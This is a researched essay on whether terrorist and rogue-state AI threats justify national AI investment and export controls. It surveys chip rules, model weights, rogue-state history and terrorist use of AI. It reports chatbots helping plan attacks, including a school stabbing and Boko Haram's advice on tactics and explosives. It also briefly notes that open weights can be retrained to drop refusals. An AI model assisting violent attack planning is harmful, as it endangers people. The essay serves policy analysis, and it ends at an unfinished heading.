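# Export controls and the threat of terrorist and rogue-state AI as arguments for national AI investment

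## What does the argument say, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Governments, AI companies and strategists often argue that a country should invest in artificial intelligence (AI) and keep a technological lead to protect itself from terrorist groups and hostile states, which could use advanced AI against it. Export controls are a second means of protection. They are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. The United States applies them to the chips that train and run the most capable AI models, which gives the countries it cuts off a reason to invest in their own AI.

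Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of the Canadian Parliament, put a short version of the argument to two witnesses at a committee hearing on 1 December 2025. The witnesses, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety firm Conjecture, wanted Canada to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence, which Leahy defined as AI more competent than all humans at every relevant cognitive task. Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed outside the treaty and kept developing AI while Canada watched. He then asked whether Canada could "use models to defend us against rogue states and the models they would develop" (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025).

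Alfour partly agreed, saying that there is a real race before superintelligence and that a country gains from stronger systems as long as it can still steer them. But he said that once anyone builds a superintelligent system, everyone loses, including the builder, so on his view the argument holds only for a limited period.

Barrett's question also shifts from Russia and China to rogue states, and from the danger of falling behind to defence. Either shift can make evidence for one claim look like evidence for another.

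### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI can give small groups destructive power that they would otherwise lack.
2. Rogue actors want that power and could get it.
3. A national lead in AI, export controls or both would delay their access or blunt its effects.
4. Public investment secures the lead.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the cost and the new risks.

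Here, "rogue actors" means terrorist groups and small pariah states, as it does in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A national lead is how many months or years a country's best AI models are ahead of those made elsewhere.

Whether AI gives small groups destructive power depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a web search. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which some participants have a model, others have only the internet, and both groups attempt the same task. A test in which a model answers hard questions about viruses is weaker evidence, because the answers may also be in a textbook and because someone who knows a method may still be unable to carry it out. Hendrycks and his co-authors name bioweapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as the main dangers.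 A model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself, because the attack takes place on computers, whereas a biological attack needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. A finding about hacking therefore does not apply to biological attacks.

The claim about rogue actors assumes that they have both a motive and an opportunity to misuse AI, and each assumption needs its own evidence. Court records, intelligence reports and the groups' own publications provide evidence about motive. AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned provide some evidence about opportunity, but each company sees only its own service, and a person who downloads a model and runs it at home leaves no record with the developer. North Korea has more opportunity than a cell of ten people because it can employ engineers and buy hardware through front companies, while the cell mostly has to use what is already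 available.

The claim about delay involves two different lengths of time. A national lead is how long foreign developers take to match a country's best models. Protection against terrorists depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) and its availability to rogue actors. Suppose a developer in country A builds a model with some dangerous skill in January, and the best developer in country B matches it in October. Country A then has a nine-month lead. But if a second company in country A publishes a model with the same skill in April for anyone to download, the diffusion lag is three months. Extending the lead over country B to eighteen months would not change that lag.

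Rogue actors can obtain an AI capability by building it, stealing it, buying it from a foreign supplier, downloading it, or misusing a commercial service. The quickest route determines how far they lag behind the frontier. A national lead delays only the routes that depend on foreign developers. To judge the argument, a reader therefore needs to know when a capability first appeared at the frontier, when a freely available model matched it, and what limited access in the meantime. Even a long lag helps little unless somebody uses the time to repair software or stock medicines.

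It is hard to know what would have happened without public investment. Private companies already spend heavily on AI, so a government has to show that its money adds something they would not have built. A country without a frontier developer may have to claim less for its investment. Its money may buy sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a state can keep using without another state's permission. That can be useful, but a country can have it and still be years behind the leading developers.

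To judge the last premise, a reader needs to compare the investment with other uses of the same money, such as vaccines, policing or the security of hospitals and power grids. The reader also needs to estimate the harm the investment might do, since a country that builds the most dangerous model also creates something worth stealing. Leahy's objection applies to this premise too, because he told the committee that an uncontrolled race between countries is in no one's interest. This premise has the weakest evidence of the five because it depends on the probability of catastrophes that have not happened.

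### Staying ahead, denying access and building defences

People draw three different conclusions from the threat of rogue actors: that a country should invest to stay ahead, that it should deny AI to others, and that it should build defences. Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss similar aims in separate chapters on nonproliferation and competitiveness, but people tend to raise them together in political debate.

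The cases for staying ahead, for denial and for defence need different support. The case for staying ahead requires all five premises. The case for denial requires the claims about destructive power and rogue actors, plus evidence that controls delay access without unacceptable drawbacks. It does not require public investment in AI, because a country with no AI industry can still stop smuggled chips at its ports. The case for defence requires the least. If AI-assisted attacks are likely, a hospital is safer when it fixes the flaws in its software, whichever country made the model that found them.

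If rogue actors will have a given capability within months whatever anyone does, a lead in AI and export controls are both less useful against them, and defences are more useful. Defenders may need strong models, which gives a country a reason to secure access to them. Barrett's question supports little more than that. Canada doesn't need to make the best model in the world to use models for its defence, although defence gets harder if the attacker's model is much better than the defender's.

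### Chips, weights and remote access

Developers train an AI model rather than write it line by line, a process Leahy described to the committee as growing a model from vast amounts of data with enormous computing power. In rough outline, the developer of a language model starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. Software shows the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece of a word, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months. In further rounds, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who holds them can run the model without its developer.

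Running one copy of the model for one user takes only a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. A computer loads the weights onto its chips, converts the user's question into numbers, passes them through the network and produces the answer piece by piece. Serving millions of users still takes large data centres.

A government can try to intervene at the chips, at the weights or at remote access.

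Chips are physical objects that customs officers can inspect and manufacturers can count. Leahy compared them with the materials of nuclear weapons, which are easier to control because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build, and said that data centres share some of these properties. Controls on chips can slow down an organisation that wants to train a large model or run one for many users, but they do little against a person who has a finished model and modest hardware.

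A model's weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost, and a person with a copy can train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders can get the weights by stealing them or because the developer publishes them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, and Alfour urged limits on such releases because nobody can take a published model back. The law has barely addressed these releases. In January 2025 the United States introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not release them, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The requirement did not cover open-weight models, which are the easiest for a terrorist to obtain. The government never enforced the framework that contained this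 requirement, and the National Law Review (2026) reports that a rule released on 16 November 2026 removed it.

"Remote access" can refer to two activities, but in export law it usually means renting chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology. US officials had earlier advised that such a service fell outside the export rules. The November 2026 rule changed this for large customers. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

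TPP, the measure of chip power in US export rules, is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP close to that, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. A small group that rents a machine with eight H100s uses about 1 percent of the permitted amount, so the rule affects companies that train or serve large models rather than groups of that size.

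The other kind of remote access is ordinary use, in which a person types a question into a developer's website or connects a program to its service. The user receives neither chips nor weights, so preventing misuse depends on the developer checking who its customers are, training the model to refuse, and watching for suspicious accounts. For a terrorist group, these safeguards and the supply of open-weight models probably matter more than any rule about chips, but chips matter a great deal for a state that wants to train its own frontier model.

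### Who counts as a rogue state

"Rogue state" is a political label for a state that, in the speaker's view, defies international rules and threatens others. It has no legal definition, so speakers decide which states it covers. They apply it most often to North Korea and Iran, but the US State Department used it for Cuba in an August 2026 statement on arms purchases, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Targeting Cuban Arms, Foreign Military* (2026).

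The nearest legal category in the United States is "state sponsor of terrorism". The State Department may list a country that has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism", according to the statute quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026). Listing brings penalties that include limits on US aid and bans on defence exports. The department rescinded Syria's designation on 24 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Cuba, Iran and North Korea remain on the list, according to *Syria Removed from U.S. Terror Sponsor List After Nearly Five Decades* (Morales, 2026).

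The law sets a test for putting a country on the list, but politics also influences the decision. The Week's *Why Cuba and 3 other countries* (2025) reports that the Biden administration took Cuba off in January 2025 and President Trump put it back a week later. Cuba's conduct can hardly have changed much in that week. So being on the list is a poor guide to which states might misuse AI. The list also leaves out terrorist groups, which the United States sanctions by name under separate rules.

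AI chip controls rely mainly on a longer list, Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo. The list appears in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls. The Vanguard USA counts 22 members. They include Iran and North Korea, as well as China and Russia, which are not on the terrorism list. Haiti and the Central African Republic are also in the group, though their frontier models are not a concern, because arms embargoes can have many causes. Most applications to send advanced chips to any of these countries face a presumption of denial.

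In practice the controls mainly target China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules of October 2022 and October 2023 aimed to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, which the Bureau described in April 2024 as "critical for military advantage". A legal analysis of the 2023 revision, Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), identified continued US leadership in AI as the agency's primary concern. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the current approach as narrower controls aimed at China (including Hong Kong) and Macau.

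An argument about terrorists may therefore be used to justify a policy about a rival power. The two could be connected, since a Chinese company could publish or sell a model that a terrorist group then uses, but anyone who relies on that connection has to show it. If China replaces the rogue actors in the five premises, the argument changes from the start. China already has nuclear weapons and a large scientific establishment, so unlike a small group, it does not lack destructive power. It clearly wants advanced AI. The dispute is then about military balance and how long controls can hold back a country with its own chip industry, and studies of what a lone attacker can do with a chatbot do not help settle it.

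## Where did the argument come from, and who makes it now?

American officials used the threat of rogue states to justify spending and trade restrictions long before anyone applied it to AI. Anthony Lake (1994), in *Confronting Backlash States*, made an influential early version of the argument while he was President Clinton's national security adviser. He wrote that a few regimes were resisting a worldwide trend towards democracy and free markets, and that the United States had to contain and eventually transform them. Iran and Iraq troubled him most, because they defied efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and bordered the Persian Gulf. Lake compared the task with the containment of the Soviet Union.

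### From the Soviet Union to rogue states

Michael Klare directed a peace and security studies programme based at Hampshire College. In a 1995 C-SPAN interview about his book *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws*, he argued that the Pentagon had built a new strategy around rogue states because it could no longer use the Soviet Union to justify its budget, then $270 billion a year. He called "rogue state" a manufactured term and expected countries to move in and out of the category.

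His main evidence was a sequence of dates, which he took from an official Pentagon history and laid out again in *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998), an essay for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989. Six days later General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed to President Bush that the armed forces prepare for wars with rising regional powers instead of a world war with the Soviet Union. Powell feared that Congress would otherwise cut the forces without a plan. Bush announced the strategy on 2 August 1990, hours after Iraqi troops began invading Kuwait, but his staff had written the speech weeks earlier.

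Defenders of the strategy pointed to the Gulf War, which followed it. Dick Cheney, Bush's defence secretary, told Congress in March 1991 that the war was the type of conflict the country would most likely face again. William Perry, who held the same post under Clinton, said that a rogue nation with a nuclear bomb would be among the most serious threats in the world. Iraq turned out to have made elaborate preparations for nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, which gave their case some support. Kirkus Reviews criticised Klare's *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* for assuming that the Pentagon "can do no right or good".

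Klare's dates show that the Pentagon was looking for a new threat before Iraq became one. They don't show that the threat was imaginary, because an institution can benefit from a real threat. His claim about budgets also needs qualifying, because Powell's plan cut the active force from 2.1 million people to 1.6 million. The rogue-state threat therefore helped to slow the cuts after the Cold War rather than fund an expansion.

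Klare's case was stronger on how large a force the threat could justify. In 1993 the Clinton administration reviewed the strategy and kept most of it, including forces for two regional wars at nearly the same time. Its planners assumed an enemy with 2,000 to 4,000 tanks and 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft. By 1998, Klare wrote in MERIP, Iraq had about a third of that strength, and only North Korea came close in numbers, though most experts thought its weapons far inferior to South Korea's. Officials had shown that some danger existed, but it was much harder to show that the danger required a force of that size.

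Klare also considered what might replace the rogue states if they no longer seemed a credible threat. One candidate was a "peer competitor", a major power such as China, which he thought would be a useful rationale for keeping a large high-technology military.

### Missile defence and the forecast of 1998

Missile defence allows a better test, because its supporters relied on a forecast that specified a number of years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In the 1990s the Clinton administration and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the United States to have 15 years' notice of any new missile threat to its territory, according to Brookings' *Everyone's Wrong About 'Star Wars'*. Congress then set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, to re-examine the question.

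Many countries had copied the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) argued that a country with a well-developed Scud industry and foreign help could fly an intercontinental missile within about five years of deciding to build one. It warned that North Korea and Iran "would be able to inflict major destruction on the U.S." in that time, and Iraq within ten years. It added that the U.S. government might not know about the decision for several of those years.

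Congress had not asked the commission how to respond to the threat, and the commission's members disagreed about it, but others quickly proposed a response. *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called for a first set of defences costing about $3 billion and ready in fiscal year 2002, followed by space-based interceptors and lasers. At a Heritage event, published as *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, the host said that world events had already begun to validate the report, and his examples included the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan. Those tests took place two months before the report, and neither country was on the usual list of rogue states. Klare thought the tests were perhaps the greatest blow to the rogue doctrine, because they showed that the demand for nuclear weapons did not come mainly from rogue states.

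In *Rumsfeld Reprise*, Greg Thielmann checked the forecast in 2003, five years after it was made. None of the newer missile states had flight-tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. North Korea first flew an intercontinental missile in July 2017, nineteen years after the report. Iran had not flown one by then, and Iraq's government fell in 2003 without one.

The commission's five years ran from a government's decision to acquire a missile, so it had not predicted one by 2003. Because a government might make that decision in secret, the absence of a missile could always mean that it had not yet decided. Thielmann accepted this and concluded that the members had been wrong about these states' intentions, their speed, or both. But the report also described North Korea and Iran as already pursuing missiles that could reach American territory, and many readers understandably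 took the five years to have begun. Forecasts about dangerous AI can have the same weakness when they describe what a group could do if it tried but not how likely it is to try.

The forecast had defenders even after the deadline seemed to have passed. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* said that every country the commission had worried about, except Iraq, had become more capable, and that nonproliferation efforts had partly succeeded. If so, restrictions may have caused some of the delay, which would count in favour of denial. Thielmann also noted that most potential suppliers had promised to withhold help, but he gave more weight to the difficulty of the engineering, since a long-range missile needs several stages, precise guidance and a warhead that survives re-entry.

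The report changed how the government described threats. In 1999 the intelligence agencies for the first time presented what enemies could do over the next 15 years as well as what analysts thought most likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. 'Serious,' Report Warns*. They also began to count a missile as a threat from its first flight test, rather than once it was ready for use, as Thielmann explained. State Department analysts disagreed publicly and made the better forecast, saying in February 2001 that only North Korea could threaten American territory with missiles in that decade, and only if it ended its pause in long-range tests.

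The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built the defences. *Homeland Missile Defense in U.S. Strategy*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the country had 36 interceptors in Alaska and California by the end of 2016, with eight more due within a year. It describes them as a limited defence against North Korea and potentially Iran. The interceptors were in place when the North Korean missile finally flew, so a supporter can fairly say that the country prepared in time. Thielmann objected that the money went to a distant danger while American troops and allies already faced shorter-range missiles.

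The enemy named in this argument has also changed more than once. A University of Maryland working paper, *Increasing Nuclear Threats through Strategic Missile Defense* (2020), describes how officials justified missile defence by pointing to China in the 1960s and to North Korea, Iraq and Iran after the Cold War.

### Computers and encryption

Export controls of the same period tested whether a government could keep a general-purpose technology from hostile states and terrorists. From 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Close allies could buy what they wanted. Sales to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed a licence if the machine was faster than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second, or 2,000 million for military buyers. Iran, Iraq, North Korea and four other states, in the last tier, could buy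 almost nothing.

Ordinary computers soon reached these speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop machine, the Power Mac G4, by boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. Buyers could also get around a limit on each machine by connecting many small computers to do the work of a large one. The government raised the limits repeatedly, and in January 2002 it set the figure for the third tier at 190,000 million operations, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. The tiers may have inconvenienced a state's weapons designers for a few years, but they are unlikely to have affected a terrorist group, which could buy a desktop computer in a shop. Current chip rules, by contrast, target processors that developers use by the thousand.

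Terrorists featured more prominently in the dispute about encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that terrorists and drug traffickers were using encryption to hide their plans.

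He was right about that, but the controls did little to stop them. An American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, had released strong encryption software in 1991, and it spread abroad over the internet. Meanwhile, foreign customers of American companies got weak products. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped the limits on key length for most retail products, subject to a technical review. It kept the ban for the seven states then listed as supporting terrorism.

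Freeh had good evidence that dangerous people wanted encryption, but this didn't prove that a control would keep it from them. The comparison with AI has limits, because one skilled programmer could write encryption software, but nobody can train a frontier model alone. The two cases look much more alike, though, once a developer publishes a model's weights.

### What the advocates of AI investment ask for

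Klare's point about institutional interest also applies to today's advocates, because several lead or have led technology companies that could gain from public spending or from limits on Chinese competitors. That interest is a reason to check which enemy they cite in support of each request, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, which published its final report in March 2021. The commissioners warned that criminals and terrorists would use AI in cyberattacks and in commercial drones, but most of their case for spending concerned China. They wanted the government to raise its spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and to keep American chip manufacturing at least two generations ahead of China's. They also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join in controls on chip-making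 equipment.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, focuses even more on China and gives terrorists and small hostile states only a minor part. He argued that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade and give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a healthy American lead would leave time to make it safe. He asked AI companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies and build their largest data centres in the United States, and he expected the government to eventually take over the effort to build superintelligence.

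Schmidt returned to the subject in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reject a government project to reach superintelligence first. They expect that China could see such a project by satellite and would sabotage it rather than wait to learn who had won. They propose a three-part strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

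Deterrence is about the great powers. If one state comes close to building an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals have reason to disable the project whether or not the builders can control it, because an uncontrolled system endangers everyone and a controlled one puts the rivals at the builder's mercy. The rivals could begin with spying, then covertly tamper with the model's training, then attack the data centre's cooling or power, and in the extreme use missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It argues that the leading AI powers are already in this standoff and that governments should make it more stable.

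They do not expect threats to restrain rogue actors, who are less predictable, so they propose to limit what those actors can do. Governments would track chips, developers would guard model weights against theft, and companies would check customers and block dangerous requests. They say these measures would give governments time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

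The chip proposal depends on a comparison with enriched uranium, much like the one Leahy drew for the Canadian committee. More uranium allows a more powerful bomb, and more compute has so far produced more capable models. The proposal cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. Under the proposal, sellers would apply for licences that name each buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would visit data centres. Unlike uranium, a chip can estimate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from signal travel times, and could shut itself down in the wrong country.

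Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case for watching anyone who wants to train a frontier model. Their comparison with uranium is weaker for terrorists, because every bomb needs its own uranium, while a single training run can supply any number of users with copies of the weights. They recognize this, comparing the weights of a dangerous model to a bioweapons cookbook, and want an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. They suggest that such a release could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

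The authors argue for government spending on grounds of competitiveness. They want governments to subsidise factories for advanced chips, secure supplies of drones and make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. Their main reason for the factories is that the world depends on Taiwan for high-end chips. A Chinese invasion could cut off the West's supply, and they report that many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance of one within the next decade. They also estimate that China spends as much on its chip industry each year as the United States committed in total under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

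A table in the paper matches each threat to a response. It pairs terrorism with nonproliferation, and the shifting basis of economic power with domestic chip manufacturing. The paper therefore never cites terrorism as a reason to fund chip factories. Export controls appear under both nonproliferation and competitiveness, so a reader still has to ask which purpose a given control serves.

China also has two roles in the strategy, as the rival in the chapters on deterrence and competitiveness and as a possible partner against rogue actors. The strategy notes that Washington helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, and expresses the hope that China will guard its AI chips for the same selfish reasons. An American government that followed this advice would have to compete with China and ask for its help at the same time, which may be difficult. The strategy cites the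 ABM Treaty as a model of restraint between rivals, but the rogue-state forecast of 1998 helped to bring that treaty down.

The Trump administration argued differently in *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which presents AI as a global race for economic and military dominance with China as the main competitor. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. It also recommends location checks on advanced chips and tighter controls on the equipment that makes them. It mentions terrorists mostly in the passages on biosecurity, where it proposes screening the customers of companies that make DNA to order. But it also encourages open-weight models as a way to spread American technology and values, although terrorists can download them too. Hendrycks and his co-authors would forbid such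 models above a certain level of danger.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for a lead in AI in several essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that democracies should build powerful AI quickly and slow their adversaries' access to chips, then share the benefits with countries that joined them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that chip controls would decide whether China could match the United States in a few years. Neither argument depends on terrorists. He gave terrorists much more attention in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he worried that AI could guide a disturbed individual through making a biological weapon. To reduce that risk, he proposed safeguards inside the models, laws requiring developers to disclose their risks, screening of DNA orders and better defences against disease. He recommended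 the ban on chip sales as a way to counter the Chinese Communist Party instead.

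## What have terrorist groups done with AI, and how much does it help them?

In the cases on public record, terrorists have mainly used AI to produce propaganda, and since 2025 more of them have also used it to plan conventional attacks. These uses are very different from the biological attack that Amodei feared.

It is much harder to say how far AI helped them. Investigators can tell from a suspect's chat log that he asked a chatbot for help, but not whether he would have failed with a search engine.

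### Propaganda, translation and recruitment

The best-known AI propaganda came from Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. It released AI-generated news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, and used a synthetic newsreader to report on an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, that May. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, points out that synthetic presenters help the makers of such videos avoid identification and capture.

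The bulletins attracted a lot of attention but did not become routine. Wells (2025), a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, found in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that groups still made most of their material with ordinary audio, video and image tools. Wells also noted that most AI-generated Islamic State material came from supporters rather than official accounts. Far-right extremists in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland used AI images more widely to attack immigration, but an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities found AI-generated content in only about 2 percent of their posts on X between January and May 2025.

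Translation is probably where AI saves these groups the most work. Islamic State supporters have used it to repackage and translate articles from *al-Naba*, the group's weekly newspaper. CSIS observes that extremist groups once needed translators and dedicated media teams to reach several countries. One sympathiser with a chatbot can now do much of that work. But more propaganda in more languages does not necessarily bring more recruits. Wells saw little sign of a surge in terrorist material online, or of AI-made propaganda reaching new audiences or affecting them more strongly.

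There is even less evidence that AI helps terrorist groups recruit. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered a guide to radicalising people with chatbots, according to CSIS, but researchers have yet to show that a chatbot brought anyone into a terrorist group. The most frequently cited case, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, did not involve a group. Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He and a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth, and a court later convicted him of treason rather than terrorism.

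A chatbot might still further radicalise someone who already holds extremist beliefs. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, said she saw no clear evidence that AI was creating more terrorists. But she said it can validate a person's grievances and encourage beliefs he already holds.

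### Reconnaissance and attack planning

AI can quickly collect and summarise what is publicly known about a building or a person. But terrorists could already study targets from their laptops, and commercial drones let them look at a site more closely. DW reports that attackers and plotters in several countries, including Canada, Israel and Austria, used AI for planning, surveillance or visualisation, but security agencies often don't disclose how. For reconnaissance, too little is public to show whether AI changed the result of any attack.

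More is known about attack planning. In January 2025 a man in Las Vegas used generative AI to help plan an explosion in which he died by suicide. In June 2025 police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he claimed to have used AI to help make it.

Between those two incidents, in May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had researched the attack with ChatGPT for nearly four months, according to the court records described in SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks*, though stabbing someone requires little technical knowledge. A court convicted him of three attempted murders but found him not criminally responsible because of his mental state.

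Wells reviewed these three cases and found that AI gave none of the attackers a capability that would have been hard to get elsewhere. He also doubted whether at least two of the cases counted as terrorism.

The bombing in Delhi in November 2025 has a clearer link to a terrorist group. India's National Investigation Agency alleges that the main suspect, whom it connects to al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent, learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. This is an accusation in a charge sheet, not a court's finding. Because it names YouTube as well as ChatGPT, it does not show that he needed the chatbot. The public evidence does not establish that AI was decisive in any of these four cases.

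Larger counts have the same problem. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The list covers mass violence as well as terrorism, according to the group's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The deaths occurred in cases where an attacker used AI, but some or all of them might have happened without it.

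Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Broekaert and Webber that found a significant increase in plots involving commercial AI tools during 2025. Wells had expected this because people, including terrorists, increasingly ask chatbots what they used to ask search engines. So some of the increase reflects the general popularity of chatbots. To find out whether AI also makes plotters more capable, researchers would need to compare the success rates of plotters who used AI and similar plotters who did not.

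### Boko Haram

The strongest evidence that AI has helped a terrorist group comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of Boko Haram, an insurgent movement whose war has killed about 43,000 people. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They came from both factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS.

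Juelich's interviewees described terrorist groups using AI in an organised way. The Islamic State began training ISWAP to use AI in around 2023 and supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The factions set up teams of five to 20 people who asked chatbots about tactics, logistics, explosives and the upkeep of stolen weapons, then passed the answers on for daily operations. This is much more organised than the use described in an earlier analysis from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. GNET had said that terrorist groups in Africa used AI with little sophistication, and that ISWAP, for example, used it to edit videos and messages.

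In one case, AI seems to have affected the result of an attack. Trenches around army bases had stopped ISWAP's fighters, who had seen motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film and asked AI how to do the same. The Decoder reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member said in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that they were able to jump in their next attack. AI may have helped, but the idea came from the film and the fighters learned the skill through practice.

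Juelich's evidence is what former members remember and chose to tell her. They may have credited AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers, who arrived at about the same time. Most of the use they described was in 2023 and 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then. Still, accounts from 27 people in two rival factions are harder to dismiss than a single boast in a propaganda magazine, and the teams and paid subscriptions suggest commanders thought the help was worth having.

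The interviewees named six AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All but DeepSeek are American. Boko Haram was already using the leading country's products, so a larger American lead over China would not have kept those five from the group.

### Why have most groups been slow to adopt AI?

Wells found that terrorists had adopted AI slowly and piecemeal. He wrote before Juelich published her study, and Boko Haram is an exception to his finding, but his explanation may still hold for many other groups. He compared terrorists with organised criminals, who quickly took up AI for fraud, fake identity documents and hacking.

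He used the comparison to test several possible reasons for terrorists' limited use of AI. A lack of money or skill explains little, because many AI tools are free and easy to use. Websites are also unlikely to be removing most AI-made propaganda, since they struggle to remove other propaganda. Old, hierarchical organisations may be slow to change, but some criminal groups of that type have adopted AI successfully. Ideology is a more plausible obstacle, since criminals mostly care whether a tool works, while a religious movement may distrust text written by a machine. The simplest reason may be that AI has not yet helped terrorists much and their existing methods work well enough.

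Those methods are mostly simple. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. It adds that a failed experiment can expose a whole network. More technically sophisticated attacks do not necessarily kill more people. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons in an Orlando nightclub. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI concluded that their sender was a biological weapons researcher working for the US government.

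The record of earlier warnings about new technology also gives some reason to treat warnings about AI with caution. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack the United States through its computers. Many states and criminals have since carried out cyberattacks, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent. Asia Times summarises the argument as existing tactics becoming cheaper, faster and easier. Most of what Juelich found fits this description, since Boko Haram used AI for the kind of war it was already fighting. But many small improvements can add up to a new capability. She says that better recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication together made coordinated drone attacks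 on several sites possible, and that no single improvement would have been enough. If she is right, AI can make a group much more dangerous without giving it any secret knowledge.

### Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models

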